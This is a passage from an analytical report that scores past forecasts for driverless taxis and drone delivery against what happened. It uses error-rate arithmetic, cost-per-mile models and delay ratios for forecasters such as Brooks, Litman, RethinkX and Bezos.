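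The cause of London's delay is just as hard to settle. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) describes the reason as "legal rather than technical". Wayve and Uber licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which by law must have a driver. Yet Britain opened a separate permit scheme for driverless services on 15 May, and by early September no operator in London had completed even its first stage. A company may choose the older route because the new one is slow, or because its cars are not ready to go without a driver. Kersley lists technical trouble among the causes, alongside infighting at the city's transport authority. Witnesses also told the London Assembly Transport Committee about test cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres.

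### Why 99 per cent looked nearly finished

Most of the hopeful forecasters had ridden in self-driving cars or at least watched them. By the mid-2010s, a good prototype could drive for an hour in ordinary traffic without a mistake, so the work seemed nearly done.

The inference fails because it uses the wrong measure of progress. If a prototype makes a serious error once every 10 miles, and its engineers reduce this over two years to once every 1,000 miles, the share of miles it drives without a serious error rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent. Most passengers will then never see such an error. The remaining 0.1 per cent wrongly suggests that the work is almost done.

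Suppose, however, that a public service needs no more than one serious error in a million miles. The engineers have divided the error rate by ten twice, and they have to do so three more times. If each tenfold cut takes a year, as the first two did, the project needs three more years and has come only two fifths of the way. In general, if *f* is the current error rate, *g* is the rate the service requires and τ is the time needed for each tenfold cut, the remaining time is:

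*T* = τ × log₁₀(*f*/*g*)

The same car can seem almost perfect to a forecaster who looks at the percentage of miles driven without an error, and less than half finished to one who counts tenfold cuts in the error rate.

Progress may be slower than the formula implies, because τ may not stay constant. As engineers fix the common problems, the remaining ones are rarer, and engineers cannot easily fix a problem they have never seen. Testing also takes longer as errors become rarer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car makes fewer than one serious error in *N* miles, engineers need about 3*N* miles of driving without one. For a rate of one in 1,000 miles, that is 3,000 miles, which a small fleet can cover in an afternoon. For one in a million, it is 3 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 300 days at 100 miles a day each.

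Deaths are harder still to assess, because American drivers cover very roughly 100 million miles for each road death. By this method, the same hundred cars would have to drive for about 82 years to show that a driverless car does at least as well. A company can shorten this by using simulation, running a larger fleet, or counting minor crashes and near misses as a guide to serious ones, but it cannot learn much about deaths from an impressive demonstration.

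At least one forecaster from the period took this into account. In a 2017 passage that Gizmodo Australia reprints, the consultancy McKinsey predicted that level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, at first only in particular places and for particular uses. It also warned that validation might take years because the cars had to handle many uncommon situations. This mostly hopeful forecast, based on what the technology could do, was right, as Waymo's Phoenix service opened about three years later, in one place and for one use.

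Gizmodo Australia's version of the argument is that driving correctly 80 per cent of the time is not so hard, and that the difference between 2021 and 2030 is getting to 100 per cent. The first claim is fair, but the second sets a standard that no human driver meets and no regulator requires. A service needs an error rate low enough for its passengers, its insurers and the authorities, and that rate is well above zero. Anyone who requires 100 per cent will forecast that self-driving cars will never arrive, which is already wrong because Waymo carries passengers in them.

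Tesla says an upgraded part of its latest driving software made critical interventions 25 times rarer. Templeton takes such a large jump as a sign that the earlier version was much worse than its admirers believed, because improvements should get harder as a system approaches superhuman safety. By the same arithmetic, a factor of 25 is about 1.4 tenfold cuts. That is a lot for one release, but its importance depends entirely on the starting point, which Tesla has not published. If the earlier version needed a critical intervention every 100 miles, the new one needs one every 2,500 miles and is far from ready to drive alone, but if the earlier version needed one every 40,000 miles, the new one needs one only every million.

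### The doubters

The best-known early doubt about the technology appears in *The New Division of Labor* (2004), by the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that computers would struggle to take over. The driver has to combine a lot of information about other cars, pedestrians and signals, and Levy and Murnane could hardly imagine how anyone would write the rules for this.

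Levy and Murnane gave no date, so their forecast has no delay ratio. Still, their example of the left turn turned out to be a poor one. Google was testing cars in ordinary traffic by 2010, and Waymo's cars now routinely turn left. Their premise may still have been correct, since nobody has written down a complete set of rules for turning left. Engineers instead trained much of the system on examples, which does not require such rules. The argument failed because Levy and Murnane treated the limits of one method as a reason to doubt that the goal could be reached at all.

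Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at Berkeley, wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that a car able to drive itself in every situation (level 5) would not arrive until about 2075. Nothing has refuted his forecast, because no company claims to have such a car. But less than a fifth of the time he allowed has passed, so this is very weak evidence that he is right. The forecast also has almost no bearing on robotaxis, since he could be right about 2075 even if passengers in every large city ride in level 4 cars for decades before then.

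Other doubters seem to have followed the mood of the industry. Business Insider, which had expected a fully capable car in 2019, ran a story in 2020 suggesting that total autonomy could be decades away. Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public that year.

In January 2026 Brooks judged that Tesla's planned robotaxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment", and that the company was not on a path to a real service. Tesla put this model, the Cybercab, into service in Austin on 3 September, and by the end of October Cybercabs made up half its Texan fleet. If "years" means at least two, Brooks predicted a wait of 24 months or more and the actual wait was eight, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at most 0.33. Brooks might reply that a small and possibly supervised fleet is not a realistic deployment, and he would have a point if Templeton's suspicion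 is correct.

In two posts from 2017, Brooks pointed out unexpected consequences and edge cases for self-driving cars. He later traced both criticisms to a single assumption. He thinks the executives expected driverless cars to replace human drivers one for one on unchanged streets, whereas earlier changes in transport had required new infrastructure, from Roman roads to air traffic control. He believes self-driving cars could have come much sooner if cities had put equipment along the roads, and that the confident forecasts stopped people from discussing this.

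Waymo opened its first fourteen services on ordinary streets, so special roads were not necessary. We cannot know whether instrumented roads would have been quicker, because that depends on how fast cities would have built them. Cities generally do not build infrastructure faster than companies write software.

Brooks tells a story from November 2025 that shows both the strength and the limits of the argument from rare situations. A large delivery truck was unloading outside his house, on a steep street in San Francisco, with a nine-foot load hanging over the back. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked toward the car until it backed up, but it tried twice more. He writes that any human driver would have understood that the truck was going to leave uphill, and would have turned around. Eventually the car did turn, paused, and drove away. Brooks infers that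 a remote worker had told it where to go.

The doubters were right that rare situations would keep turning up and that the cars would handle some of them badly. Cars can also mishandle common situations. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after cars drove into an active construction zone. But these failures would rule out a service only if the cars had to handle every situation by themselves, wherever it occurred. Waymo avoided many rare situations by choosing its streets and referred others to people working remotely, so it could open to the public long before the cars could cope with everything.

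The difficulty of rare situations was a good reason to forecast that no car would drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, by 2020. Forecasting that there would be no driverless taxis by 2020 also required asking what a company would do with a car that drove very well but couldn't handle every situation, and what it would cost to keep a person available for the situations it couldn't handle.

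## Self-driving cars: forecasts from cost, operations and regulation

Forecasters who reasoned from cost disagreed at least as widely as those who reasoned from the technology. RethinkX, a think tank, argued in 2017 that robotaxis would become so cheap that by 2030 they would carry almost everyone in the United States. Two years later, two researchers at MIT calculated that a robotaxi would cost at least twice as much per mile as one's own car. Much of the disagreement was about how busy each robotaxi would be and how many people would have to look after it.

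### The cost of a paid mile

A robotaxi company pays for wear on the car, energy, cleaning and insurance on every mile, including the miles its cars drive empty. It pays its remote staff by the hour. The cost of a mile that earns a fare is therefore roughly:

*C* = (*v* + *e* + *k* + *i*) / *u* + *w* / (*n* × *h*)

Here *v* is the price of the car divided by the miles it lasts, and *e*, *k* and *i* are the costs of energy, cleaning and insurance per mile driven. *u* is the share of miles driven with a paying passenger, and *h* is the number of paid miles each car drives per hour. As before, *w* is the hourly cost of a remote helper and *n* is the number of cars per helper.

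Suppose a remote helper costs $30 an hour and each car drives 12 paid miles an hour. With one helper per car, remote help adds $2.50 to every paid mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2020) reports that human-driven taxis generally cost $2 to $3 a mile. A company with one helper per car would therefore save almost nothing by removing the driver. With ten cars per helper, the cost of remote help falls to 25 cents a mile. With 43, roughly Waymo's ratio in early 2026, it is about 6 cents.

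Among the other costs, a car that costs $100,000 and lasts 400,000 miles would add 25 cents a mile. Energy might add 5 cents and cleaning 10 cents, the top of Litman's range for cleaning. *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* (Niedermeyer, 2019) gives the MIT researchers' figure for insurance as $9,600 a year, which is 16 cents a mile if the car drives 60,000 miles a year. These costs total 56 cents for each mile driven, or $1.12 for each paid mile if half the miles are empty.

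| Assumption | Cost of a paid mile |
|---|---|
| Ten cars per helper, half of all miles paid | $1.37 |
| One car per helper | $3.62 |
| 43 cars per helper | $1.18 |
| Ten cars per helper, but each car costs $200,000 | $1.87 |
| Ten cars per helper, but 70 per cent of miles paid | $0.98 |

These figures leave out repairs, depots, mapping, engineers and profit, so a real company's costs would be higher. But they show which costs matter most. Once a helper can look after ten cars, even perfect software could save only another 25 cents a mile. The price of the car and the number of empty miles can each make a bigger difference.

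Brooks wrote in 2025 that the rate of human intervention would determine whether American robotaxis made money. This is right for a company that needs one remote assistant for every one or two cars, but Waymo uses so few per car that their cost is too small to determine whether it makes money.

### Two early estimates of high cost

The MIT researchers Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez used figures from taxi companies and car owners in San Francisco to examine what would happen if a robotaxi joined the existing market, whereas earlier studies had imagined whole cities redesigned around small shared vehicles. According to Niedermeyer, Nunes and Hernandez found that a robotaxi would cost between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile, compared with 72 cents for a privately owned car.

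The car itself was a small part of this, at a price of $15,000 that they admitted was unrealistically low. The largest costs were $250,000 for a medallion, the city's licence to run a taxi, and $211,662 a year for remote safety staff, which is roughly the cost of staffing one desk around the clock at $24 an hour. Spreading that staffing cost over more cars probably explains much of the range from $6.01 down to $1.58. In their model, adding cars stopped producing savings at about ten.

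Some of these assumptions proved too pessimistic. Waymo's assistants look after about four times as many cars as assumed, and its San Francisco service runs under state permits without medallions. The assumed price of the car was too low, so the errors partly cancel out.

In the published version, *Autonomous taxis & public health* (2020), Nunes and Hernandez calculated what it would take for autonomous taxis to match the cost of owning a car. With one passenger or party at a time, the taxis would have to be in use 100 per cent of the time instead of 52 per cent, and the company would have to cut its profit from 27 to 17 cents a mile. No taxi can be busy all the time, because it has to drive to its next passenger. Shared rides could also match that cost, but only if the average number of people in the car rose from 1.67 to 2.2.

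All of this concerns whether robotaxis can replace private cars, and has little bearing on whether they can compete with Uber. According to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019), General Motors put the cost of ride-hailing at about $3 a mile and hoped to cut it to $1 by removing the driver. Nunes and Hernandez's lowest estimate is well above $1 but only about half that $3. If they were right, a robotaxi company could still undercut Uber comfortably.

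Nunes and Hernandez recognised that the comparison with private cars also depends on how people value their time. Someone who values an hour at $20 and drives at 25 miles an hour loses 80 cents of time per mile. With the 72 cents for the car, the total is $1.52, nearly the price of the cheapest robotaxi. Passengers save the 80 cents only if they can use the time, and many would spend it looking at their phones. The Truth About Cars' *Study Says Autonomous Taxis Will Cost Users More Than Car Ownership* (2020) gives 52 cents a mile for a thrifty owner with a used car, who would still be better off driving.

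Nunes and Hernandez gave no dates, so their work has no delay ratio. They were skeptical about the price of robotaxis, and people who cited them as evidence that robotaxis would not arrive were adding a claim that they had not made.

Li, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2019), engineers at Berkeley, argued in *Regulating TNCs* that a robotaxi would have to cost less per year than a ride-hailing driver and car to be as profitable. They used New York's minimum driver pay, which came to $27.86 an hour including the car, or about $55,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. Self-driving cars at the time cost far more. Each one needed a safety driver, which made it more than twice as expensive as ordinary ride-hailing, and one start-up was leasing its vehicles to a Texas city for $14,000 a month.

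The threshold is too low because a robotaxi can work longer than a driver's eight-hour shift. A car that works 12 hours every day is on the road for 4,380 hours a year, and paying drivers for those hours at the same rate would cost about $122,000. The start-up's lease, at $168,000 a year, would still have been too expensive, but by much less than the comparison with $55,000 suggests.

Li and colleagues' argument for the safety driver was really about capability. They noted that Waymo's test drivers took over for safety reasons once every 5,500 miles, and compared this with an estimate that human drivers have an accident every 500,000 miles. But many of those takeovers would not have ended in a crash. They sensibly did not predict when the cars could run without a safety driver. Little more than a year later, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs, removing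 the safety driver, the largest item in their calculation.

### Litman's changing dates

Todd Litman, who founded the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, has published and revised the same forecast since 2013. He bases it on how long earlier improvements to cars took to spread. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years and air bags 25. Cars are expensive and last a long time, and few people replace one just to get a new feature. He therefore expects that even after self-driving cars work, it will take several decades for them to make up most of the cars on the road.

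Litman predicted in *Planners are Futurists With a Practical Bent* (2013) that the first benefits of self-driving cars, such as independent travel for wealthy people who cannot drive, would begin in the 2020s or 2030s. By February 2020 he had moved this to the 2030s or 2040s. Eight months later, anyone in Waymo's Phoenix area who could afford a taxi could ride alone in a driverless car.

Litman had a good forecast and revised it in the wrong direction shortly before the event. If the Phoenix service counts, the 2020 version has a delay ratio of at most 0.07, one of the largest errors discussed here. If the benefit has to reach ten cities, the ratio is still only about 0.65. Litman wrote that the benefits "may" begin then, which makes the error a little less serious.

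In the April 2026 edition of *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, Litman (2026) returned to forecasting these first benefits for the 2030s. The edition also includes a prediction that self-driving cars will, optimistically, be safe and reliable by 2025. This may be left over from an earlier edition, as Litman has been updating the document for thirteen years.

Litman was too optimistic in some forecasts and too pessimistic in others. In *Ready or waiting?* (2014), he assumed for the sake of argument that people would be able to buy fully self-driving cars by about 2020. That forecast has a ratio of about 2 and rising, no better than many of the executives' forecasts. He combined this hopeful date for the technology with a slow rate of adoption. He also expected the cars to have a licensed driver at the wheel throughout the 2020s, which has held up fairly well for private cars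 but was wrong for taxis.

Litman's examples are all things that people get by buying a car, but a taxi passenger doesn't have to buy one, and one company can put thousands of new cars on the road without waiting for millions of households to replace their old ones. His method works better for forecasting self-driving cars' share of all travel. His 2026 table puts that share at 0 per cent in the 2020s and 1 to 4 per cent in the 2030s. The 2020s figure is right so far, to the nearest whole number.

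### Waiting for society to agree

Some forecasters expected regulation and public opinion to delay self-driving cars longer than engineering would. A July 2017 article in Fortune argued that technology would soon stop being the main obstacle, and that "societal friction" would delay full autonomy for at least a decade. Companies would first have to settle questions of law, insurance and public trust with everyone concerned.

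If "full autonomy" means a driverless service that the public can use, it came after 3.2 years and the ratio is at most 0.32. If it means a car that can go anywhere, the forecast still stands and will have proved correct if no such car arrives before July 2027. The article also allows for "however long it takes" to reach agreement, so almost any date could fit the forecast.

The looser version failed because a company didn't need everyone's agreement to start. Waymo needed one state to let it carry passengers, and Arizona did. It could then open elsewhere as other authorities allowed it. To predict when a paid service will start, a forecaster who expects regulation to cause delay should estimate when the most willing place will allow one. How long the reluctant places will take is a separate question that matters more for widespread use.

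### Brooks's table

Brooks's 2018 forecasts are unusually useful because he put dates on the intermediate steps. Most give the earliest date he thought something could happen, and some that proved correct still show that he expected too much.

| Event | Brooks's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with marked pick-up points in a major US city | No earlier than 2021 (2022 in the original post) | Held, unless the Phoenix suburbs count |
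| Such services in ten major US cities, with cars that also have drivers at other times | No earlier than 2025 | Held; Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, without the dual use |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Likely to hold |
| A lane where driverless cars communicate and travel close together at high speed | No earlier than 2024 | Held, but too optimistic |
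| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | First date almost certain to hold; second probably too optimistic |
| Electric cars reach 30 per cent of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Almost certain to hold, but far too optimistic |

Brooks's ten-city forecast is his most impressive. Christiano had bet on ten cities by July 2023, and Brooks correctly ruled that out. But he was wrong about how self-driving taxis would develop. He imagined private cars that would work as taxis when their owners didn't need them, and thought the price of sensors would determine when this made sense. Waymo instead runs its own fleet, and Brooks now thinks the dual use is unlikely before 2050.

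In mid-2026 Brooks declared the fifty-city forecast safe, reasoning that Waymo would have about ten cities by the end of the year and would then have to grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo had 14 by September, so it now needs to grow by a factor of about 3.5, and it almost tripled its total in 2026. The forecast will probably hold, since 36 openings in a year would be a lot, but the margin is smaller than Brooks thought. The outcome also depends on how one counts cities, because Waymo's 14 are mostly metropolitan areas, and a suburb such as Chandler is large enough to appear separately among the country's hundred largest cities.

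Brooks's most optimistic forecasts were about government action. He thought cities would mark out stops, reserve lanes and eventually ban human drivers from whole districts to make it easier for self-driving cars to operate. He now says that no city, except perhaps Singapore, has even considered such a ban. Electric cars made up less than 8.5 per cent of American sales in 2025, and he recalled that enthusiasts had once called his forecast of 30 per cent too pessimistic.

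By contrast, he was too pessimistic about what a company could do on ordinary streets. He expected about a decade between taxis that stop only at marked points and taxis that go almost anywhere in their area. Waymo skipped the marked points, which is why his 2032 forecast failed so badly. Someone who believes that a machine needs help from a slow city government will forecast a late date, but the company may manage without that help.

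### The optimists who reasoned from cost

RethinkX made the boldest forecast based on cost, operations and regulation. Its report *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* (Arbib and Seba, 2017) predicted that fleets of driverless electric cars would carry 95 per cent of US passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval. Arbib and Seba explained in The National's *Transportation disruption will dramatically redraw the urban landscape* that they expected widespread approval in 2021.

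They argue that the shift to driverless cars reinforces itself. After approval, ride-hailing companies compete for customers and cut fares until they are close to cost. To survive, the companies switch to driverless electric cars, each of which is used at least ten times as much as a private car and lasts 500,000 miles. Lower fares attract more passengers, and the service improves as more cars join the road. Meanwhile, owning a petrol car gets more expensive and less convenient as fewer people do it. Most families give up their car because doing so saves an average family $5,600 a year.

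Parts of this are sensible. A busy taxi does spread the price of the car over many more miles, and Arbib and Seba saw that fleets could become common much faster than private cars, which Litman's method overlooks. They also correctly expected the service to start in cities. Libby emphasises this in *From Prediction to Reality*, RethinkX's own review after eight years. Libby points out that no robotaxi service existed in 2017 and that critics have had to drop their claims about left turns and permanent safety drivers, but doesn't mention the 95 per cent forecast.

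The forecast has not formally failed, because its deadline is still four years away, but Waymo's traffic is far below the predicted level. If each of its 500,000 weekly rides carries two people for five miles, which is probably generous, Waymo provides 260 million passenger miles a year. Arbib and Seba forecast about 6 trillion in total for 2030 (their summary has "6 billion", but this must be a slip, because the total cost they give would then come to $65 a mile). To reach 95 per cent of that, Waymo's traffic would have to grow about 22,000-fold by the end of 2030, doubling every three and a half months, whereas its fleet has recently taken most of a year to double.

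Most of the error in Arbib and Seba's forecast came from two assumptions. The first was that approval would come early enough for mass adoption to start in 2021, a year when Waymo was serving one suburban area. The second was that supply could not hold back adoption, because each robotaxi would replace many private cars. But even a smaller fleet would have to be built in time. They forecast 44 million vehicles on American roads in 2030, of which 40 per cent would be privately owned petrol cars. That leaves around 26 million others, presumably nearly all robotaxis. Waymo had just over 4,000 in September 2026.

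ARK Invest, an American investment firm, also based its forecast on cheap rides. In a 2017 estimate reproduced in Litman's 2020 edition, it put the cost of a robotaxi at about 35 cents a mile, half as much as driving a private car and a tenth as much as a taxi. Litman lists ARK among the forecasters who thought most vehicles would drive themselves by 2030. He objects that ARK appears to allow almost nothing for cleaning, administration or road charges, and that RethinkX's figure of less than 10 cents also leaves out profit and empty miles. He adds that most of the optimists have a financial interest in the industry. His objection about missing costs is stronger than the one about financial interest because anyone can check the costs.

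More modest optimists made better forecasts. In 2013 a journalist had dismissed self-driving cars as far from the market because the sensors on Google's prototypes cost $250,000 or more. Lee (2013), in *High Sensor Costs Won't Stand in the Way of the Self-Driving Future*, replied that prototype prices are a poor guide to the price of the finished product, because Google was probably buying parts made for laboratories and the military. Even the prototype price would not have ruled out a taxi. Spread over 400,000 miles, it comes to about 63 cents a mile, or $1.25 per paid mile if the taxi is empty for half of them. For a family car that lasts 150,000 miles, it would be $1.67 a mile, which almost nobody would pay.

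Freedman, Kim and Muennig (2018) drew the same distinction in *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*. They estimated that private self-driving cars would cost about $1.4 million per year of healthy life gained, falling to about $174,000 five years later. They thought driverless taxis were already cheaper than taxis with human drivers. They were right that taxis would come first, but the taxis were probably not as cheap as they believed.

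### What passengers pay now

Waymo does not publish its cost per mile, but its revenue gives a rough idea of its fares. In January 2026, Brooks put that revenue at about $350 million a year. At 500,000 rides a week, a figure Waymo reported only later that year, this would be about $13.50 a ride, or more if Waymo was giving fewer rides. If the average ride is five miles, passengers pay around $2.70 a mile or more.

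That is in the range of an ordinary taxi and slightly above the $1.50 to $2.50 that Litman gave for ride-hailing in 2020. Waymo also competes directly with human drivers. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber offers Waymo's cars through its app, and customers can decline one and wait for a human driver. In San Francisco, Brooks says he usually waits longer for a Waymo than for an Uber. Passengers evidently choose Waymo for reasons other than low price.

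Waymo had about 3,000 cars at the time and was taking in roughly $117,000 in revenue per car per year. Staffing a remote-assistance desk day and night at $30 an hour costs about $263,000 a year, or $6,100 per car if the desk serves 43 cars. Remote assistants would then take about 5 per cent of revenue. Customer agents and depot staff cost extra, and if one ride in a hundred needs a $20 visit from a gig worker, that adds 20 cents a ride. These costs don't look ruinous, but they exclude the price of the cars and the engineers' salaries. Waymo had raised $5.6 billion to expand, about sixteen times its yearly revenue, so investors were paying for much of its growth.

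### When every car asks for help at once

Average costs also hide surges in requests for help, a problem that became obvious during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. If a request takes one minute and each car makes one an hour, a helper with 43 cars is busy for 43 minutes in every hour. If a power cut makes each car ask three times an hour, each helper receives 129 minutes of work an hour and the queue grows by 69 requests an hour, while some of the waiting cars may be stopped in junctions.

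In this example, one helper for every 20 cars could keep up with the requests. That would cost 12.5 cents a paid mile instead of 6, which Waymo could surely afford. The difficulty is having the extra people ready at the right moment. Waymo chose to reduce the requests instead. In a statement that Brooks reprints, it said that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Brooks regards the checks as a leftover debugging feature that Waymo should have removed before expanding.

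On the day itself, Waymo suspended the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Brooks wonders what will happen in an earthquake, when the mobile network may fail and the staff may have their own families to look after. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. Brooks points out that dealing with them adds work for people who will already be busy, and asks whether cities will eventually tax the companies for it. On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars again contributed to hours of traffic jams in San Francisco as crowds gathered for fireworks.

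These failures support the warnings about operations more than the warnings about cost. A company can pay for more helpers, but a city can restrict a service that keeps blocking streets, however cheap it is.

### Expensive rides and late arrival

The claim that robotaxi rides would be expensive has been largely accurate, but the claim that high costs would prevent deployment was wrong, since Waymo has opened in 14 cities at roughly taxi prices. The two claims are easy to confuse because cost does limit robotaxis, though mainly in reaching the last milestone, which is providing a substantial share of all trips.

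According to Litman's 2020 figures, owning a car in the United States costs about $3,600 a year in fixed costs, plus 20 cents a mile. If a robotaxi costs *p* dollars a mile, giving up the car saves money for anyone who travels fewer than 3,600 / (*p* − 0.20) miles a year.

| Source of the price | Price per mile | Giving up a car saves money below |
|---|---|---|
| Arbib and Seba, as Litman reports them | under 10 cents | any mileage |
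| ARK Invest | 35 cents | 24,000 miles a year |
| Litman, 2026 edition | 50 cents to $1 | 12,000 to 4,500 miles |
| General Motors | $1 | 4,500 miles |
| Nunes and Hernandez, lowest estimate | $1.58 | about 2,600 miles |
| Waymo, estimated from revenue | about $2.70 | about 1,400 miles |

The average car covers about 12,000 miles a year. At ARK's price, most owners would save money by selling their cars, which would make a very rapid change at least possible, but hardly any would save money at Waymo's price. People who already take taxis are used to paying Waymo's price. To open in a new city, Waymo only has to offer them a ride they like about as well as an Uber, and its investors can cover the early losses. But it has to compete with a driving cost of 20 cents a mile to replace a car someone already owns.

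## Delivery drones: the forecasts and what happened

On 1 December 2013 Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive of Amazon, showed two small eight-rotor drones on television. He said that drones like these would carry parcels from Amazon's warehouses to customers within half an hour of an order. The programme aired on the evening before Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shops. *Amazon aims for drone delivery* (Dillow, 2013) reported that Bezos gave 2015 as the earliest date and four to five years as an optimistic estimate.

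Bezos's forecast was more careful than most of Musk's, though people now remember it as a wild promise. He told viewers not to think the service was "just around the corner" and said the hardest part would be proving to the FAA that the drones were safe. The forecast counts as mixed because he expected both the engineering and regulatory approval to take years.

### Scoring Bezos's forecast

Bezos did not say what would exist after four to five years, so the delay ratio depends on which milestone is used. In each range below, the lower figure is based on a forecast of five years and the higher figure on a forecast of four.

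| Reading of the forecast | When it happened | Years taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon delivers a parcel to a trial customer | December 2016, near Cambridge, England | 3.0 | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Some company lowers orders to city shoppers' homes | August 2018, Reykjavik | 4.7 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Amazon serves regular customers in the United States | December 2022, California and Texas | 9.1 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
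| Amazon serves ten American metropolitan areas | By August 2026 | at most 12.7 | at most 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Drones carry a substantial share of Amazon's parcels | Not yet | more than 13 | at least 2.6 |

Depending on how it is read, the same forecast was too pessimistic, almost exact or far too optimistic. The Reykjavik service was run by Flytrex, an Israeli company that flew orders for an Icelandic online shop. Flytrex began there in August 2017 and added direct drops to homes a year later, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Amazon Misses Jeff Bezos’ Bold Deadline for Drone Delivery*.

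The third reading is the fairest. Bezos was describing a service for Amazon's own customers, and his mostly American audience would have expected more than one trial customer in the English countryside, but he had not promised that drones would replace vans. On this reading, his forecast was wrong by a factor of about two. He had correctly named the regulator as a major obstacle but allowed too little time for the delay.

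### Amazon's programme

The drones Bezos showed on television could barely fly a mile, and gusts of wind tossed them around, according to *'Overpromised and underdelivered'* (Soper and Day, 2022), an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 13 current and former employees. Amazon wanted a drone that could fly far like a plane, hover over a garden like a helicopter, and navigate without human help.

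Gur Kimchi, the engineer in charge, chose to build nearly everything in-house. Staff wound copper wire around the motors' magnets by hand, which a supplier could have done faster. The team went through more than two dozen concepts before settling on an 85-pound drone that could carry a 5-pound parcel. About 85 per cent of the packages Amazon delivered were within that limit, but a former engineer on the project thought the drone was far too heavy. A heavier load needs a heavier drone, which needs more batteries, which add more weight. Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent, used a drone that weighed about 11 pounds.

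In June 2019 Jeff Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, said at a conference that deliveries would begin within "months". Employees had known that his private target, the end of that year, was unrealistic, but nobody dared to tell him. The first American customers waited another 42 months. Even if "months" meant a full year, that was 3.5 times as long as he predicted, a far worse ratio than Bezos's, even though Wilke had a nearly finished drone to look at.

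Amazon hired David Carbon, a former Boeing executive, to lead the programme in March 2020, and Kimchi left later that year. In *Amazon isn’t giving up on Jeff Bezos’ drone deliveries dream* (Herrera, 2026), former employees say that Amazon at first treated drone delivery as a technology project and hired too few people who understood the regulatory system. They also say that Carbon's arrival caused a clash of cultures, and that the project stalled while he replaced the engineers who left.

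A shortage of regulatory staff cannot explain everything that went wrong. The FAA gave Amazon permission to begin drone operations in August 2020. The following year, Amazon's drones crashed five times in four months at a test site in Oregon. In one crash, a motor failed, then two safety functions failed, and the drone fell about 160 feet and started a fire that burned 25 acres. Federal regulators then rightly questioned whether the aircraft was airworthy. Amazon also missed its goal of 2,500 test flights in 2021. It set a target of 12,000 for 2022 but had completed fewer than 200 by late February, a pace of perhaps 1,200 a year.

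By April 2022 Amazon had spent more than $2 billion and assembled a team of over 1,000 people, but still had no drone delivery service. It started one that December in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas. It has since left both places, where some residents had complained about the drones' buzzing. In the autumn of 2025 two of its drones hit a crane in Arizona, and in July 2026 another crashed into a garden in Darlington, England.

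Amazon is nonetheless expanding quickly. In the company announcement *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026), it promises to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026, six times the roughly 80 it reached in August. Amazon counts every suburb, so the expansion sounds larger than it is. It reached those 80 from just 11 sites. At the same number of cities and towns per site, it would need about 66 sites to meet its target, which means opening 55 in four and a half months.

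Amazon delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages by drone between January and mid-August 2026. Herrera compares this with an estimate by the research firm ShipMatrix that Amazon delivers nearly 20 million packages a day in the United States. If the drones had delivered 999,000 packages by 19 August, the highest number consistent with "hundreds of thousands", they would have averaged about 4,300 a day, or one in every 4,600 of Amazon's packages. So Amazon has reached the fourth milestone, service in many places, but drones have made no visible difference to how it delivers packages overall.

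### Other forecasts

Dillow published several doubts the day after the broadcast. American rules did not let even small drones fly out of the operator's sight, and the FAA had not explained what would have to change. Batteries lasted about half an hour, and less with a heavy load. Nobody had settled who would be liable for accidents. Few people in the aerospace industry believed that the FAA would meet Congress's deadline for opening the airspace to small drones.

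The doubt about the FAA was right, while the doubt about batteries was reasonable but turned out to matter less. Amazon's current drone has a top speed of 73 miles an hour, according to the trade site DroneXL. At that speed, a seven-mile flight takes under six minutes each way, which leaves some time for hovering and headwinds. But Amazon reached that speed only by abandoning the kind of drone Dillow was writing about.

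In late 2018 the drone analyst Colin Snow told the Seattle Times, according to Multichannel Merchant, that he did not think we would see "delivery of burritos or diapers in the suburbs". He gave no year or reason in the passage, so the forecast has no delay ratio and belongs under "mixed". It was wrong, since by April 2022 Wing was delivering goods from Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, to suburbs north of Dallas. Suburbs have since become the main market for drone delivery because they have gardens to deliver to and few tall buildings to avoid.

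Soper and Day wrote in the same month that it would be "years" before the FAA approved commercial drone deliveries. If approval for Amazon's first small service counts, the wait was about eight months. That is at most 0.35 times the forecast wait, if "years" means at least two. Amazon and Wing already had certificates allowing deliveries with limited numbers of pilots and drones, so on this reading the forecast was nearly out of date when it was published. If Soper and Day meant a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, the forecast has held up well.

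The best forecast with a date came from Haye Kesteloo, an editor at DroneXL, who predicted in 2018 that companies like Amazon would "make routine drone deliveries to consumers by 2025". From the middle of 2018 to the end of 2025 is 7.5 years. Amazon delivered to its first American customers after 4.5 years, a ratio of actual to forecast time of 0.6, but deliveries from two small sites were hardly routine. If the milestone is a service that people in several metropolitan areas could use on an ordinary day, 2025 is about right and the ratio is close to 1. The praise for this forecast comes from DroneXL, Kesteloo's own publication, which in December 2024 still didn't consider Amazon's service routine.

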